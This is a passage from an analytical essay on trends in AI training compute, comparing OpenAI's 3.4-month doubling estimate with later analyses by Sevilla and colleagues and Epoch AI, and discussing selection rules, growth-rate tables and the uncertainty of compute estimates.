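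The first explanation doesn't fit the paper's own numbers. If compute doubled every 3.7 months and then every 4.5, the average can't be 5.7 unless something else happened in between. The line fitted to the earlier period ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the later one starts at about 5 × 10^19. Rather than just growing more slowly, the compute used by a typical system in the data therefore fell to about a twentieth of its previous level at the split.

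The ordinary-scale group has a smaller version of the same problem, a fivefold drop at the end of 2017. The drop disappears when the researchers divide the data at the start of 2016 instead. The line for the earlier systems then ends at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, the same value at which the ordinary-scale line begins, and the doubling times are 5.3 and 5.9 months. This continuity supports a separate ordinary trend better than the comparison over OpenAI's dates does.

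The evidence that the large projects formed a distinct group is weaker. The researchers first picked them out by eye, then looked for a statistical threshold that would reproduce their choice, settling on 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date. Points chosen for lying near the upper edge of a widely scattered trend will tend to form a neat line whether or not they belong to a separate group. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 changed the large-scale doubling time for 2016 to 2022 only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the exact cut-off matters little, but this doesn't show that there were two groups.

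Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction between the large-scale group and other systems. They listed 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side, and noted that nobody outside the companies could tell whether the big projects were a new category or a continuation. They also thought the slow growth of the large-scale group might be noise. If it was real, the causes could include the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets, or large models that companies had kept to themselves.

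Later models suggest that the slow growth was temporary. The large-scale trend line stood at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in February 2022 and doubled every 10.7 months. At that rate it would have reached 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2023, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The line describes the middle of its group rather than the top, but that explains only part of the gap. The two-trend account fit the years up to 2021 better than OpenAI's line did, but it then underestimated later training compute, whereas OpenAI's line had overestimated it.

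### How much the choice of systems explains

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier given a doubling time of 6.2 months. A reader asked how much of the difference from OpenAI's estimate came from newer data and how much from the rules for choosing systems, and suspected that OpenAI's requirement of "a lot of compute for their time" explained much of it. Heim had wondered the same, but found OpenAI's rule too vague to tell which newer data points would satisfy it. Heim thought that leaving out models designed to use little compute approximated the rule. With those models included, the doubling time was about seven months.

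The 31-system comparison suggests that the selection rules matter little, but a longer list gives a different answer. Epoch AI lists 73 notable models with compute estimates between AlexNet and AlphaZero. Fitting lines to them gives these results:

| Models from September 2012 to December 2017 | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models on the list | 73 | 10 months |
| Those among the ten largest on the list when released | 34 | 5.0 months |
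| The same, with self-play counted for three Go programs | 35 | 4.1 months |

The 90% intervals are 6 to 28 months for the first row and 4.2 to 6.2 months for the second. Compute grows slowly across the full list because the list includes many small language models that did well on standard collections of text. One of them, from September 2017, used less than 1% of AlexNet's compute. Such models are notable research, but they don't show how fast the largest runs grew. Sevilla and colleagues had removed the lowest outliers from their sample, which is probably one reason they estimated much faster growth.

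The third row reflects a change in Epoch AI's data. Epoch now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of Carey's figure, and AlphaGo Master at a similarly low value. Like Epoch's figure for AlphaZero, these almost certainly leave out the compute for self-play games. Adding it back, using Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and the related figures for AlphaGo Master and AlphaZero, shortens the doubling time by almost a month.

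The reader's suspicion was therefore largely right. Counting only high-compute systems halves the doubling time in this list, though that is a legitimate choice for a claim about the largest runs. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time is still shorter than either estimate for the top ten, most likely because its sample was small and DQN and AlphaGo Zero were at extreme positions within it.

### Epoch AI's growth rates

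By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates as the 2022 paper and had stopped separating ordinary from large-scale models. It defined frontier models as the ten largest, a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. Varying the number from 1 to 20 made little difference to the growth rate. The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's November 2026 update.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
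|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 times | 5.9 to 8.0 | 4.3 months |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |
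| Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 4 to 6 | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI summarized the 2024 results as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. Growth for the top models of individual companies was fairly close to that range, at 5 times a year for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7 for Meta AI, though the interval for OpenAI ran from 3 to 10. Unlike frontier models, notable models as a whole showed no clear slowdown around 2018. A steady exponential fit their growth about as well as any alternative, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out acceleration.

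The row for all notable language models is the most useful for understanding OpenAI's result. Their training compute doubled every 3.7 months, an unusually fast rate close to OpenAI's, because they started far below the largest systems in other fields and were catching up. Growth in the largest language models slowed to 5 times a year around the middle of 2020, when they reached the overall frontier. Neural networks in general probably went through a similar phase between 2012 and 2017, when spare hardware gave them a lot of room to grow.

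These rates measure different things. The trend for all notable models shows how much compute influential research uses, including work on small budgets, and it depends heavily on what counts as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now requires over 5,000 citations for a model to qualify as highly cited, up from 1,000 in the 2022 paper. It also admits models that cost more than $1 million to train, or more than 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Recent models can therefore qualify just by using a lot of compute, while early systems cost too little to qualify this way, which tends to steepen the trend. Epoch AI's page on notable models since 2010 gives a growth rate of 4.4 times a year in its headline and 4.7 in the regression below it.

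The top-ten and top-five trends show how fast the leading developers as a group are scaling up compute. The record for the largest single run is closest to OpenAI's wording, "the largest AI training runs", but it depends on a handful of projects. That record doubled about every 5.8 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, a little more slowly than the top-five trend.

The best of these estimates to compare with OpenAI's is the one for the ten largest models from 2010 to June 2020. Like OpenAI's, it tracks the largest systems. It covers all of OpenAI's years, but also two years before them and two and a half after. Its doubling time of 4.3 months is closer to OpenAI's 3.4 than to the 5.9 months for all notable models. The 2026 figure also tracks the largest models, but only language models since 2020, so it can't show whether OpenAI was right about 2012 to 2017.

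Growth of 5 times a year is the better figure for looking ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for the most compute-intensive models, and notes that training runs would be about 3,000 times larger by 2030 if that growth continued.

### What companies no longer disclose

OpenAI relied on detailed papers in 2018, but developers seldom publish papers as detailed for their largest models now. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%, have a figure for training compute.

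The available figures vary greatly in quality. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, explains Epoch AI's three grades. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times in ten, and might come from a company's statement of how many chips it used and for how long. A "likely" estimate, perhaps from a detailed leak, should be within a factor of 10. A "speculative" estimate should be within a factor of 31, and might be based only on the compute used to train models of similar ability.

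Epoch AI cites its GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate, because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, a factor of 31 either side of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, and the upper end is above the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI's margin in 2018 was far narrower. Epoch AI's estimates also differ between pages. Its list of notable models puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the figure in its analysis of GPT-5.

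Epoch AI's compute estimates from test scores are reliable only if the models it compares turn compute into ability about equally well. If a developer has found a more efficient method, its model will score higher for the same compute and the estimate will be too high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly notes that recent compute estimates may partly reflect assumptions about other trends, such as gains in efficiency, and adds that most estimates for the largest recent runs are uncertain and informal.

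Errors that differ at random from model to model partly cancel out in a long trend, but not over short periods. Epoch AI's central estimate was that training compute for notable models grew 4.4 times a year from February 2022 to May 2024, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, which includes OpenAI's 11.5.

Errors that all go in the same direction are more serious. Epoch AI says the trend in the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at a growth rate of 5 times a year. The true rate would be about 4.1 times a year if every recent estimate were three times too high, and about 6.1 if they were all three times too low. That range is roughly as wide as Epoch AI's interval, and even the higher rate is well below OpenAI's.

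Deciding what to include in a total has also become harder. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use large amounts of compute to train models to reason, to generate synthetic data, and for distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Epoch AI's totals cover pre-training and fine-tuning, but a developer may use a separate, larger model to write the training data, and the compute used to run that model could reasonably be counted or left out. The same question arose over AlphaGo Zero's practice games.
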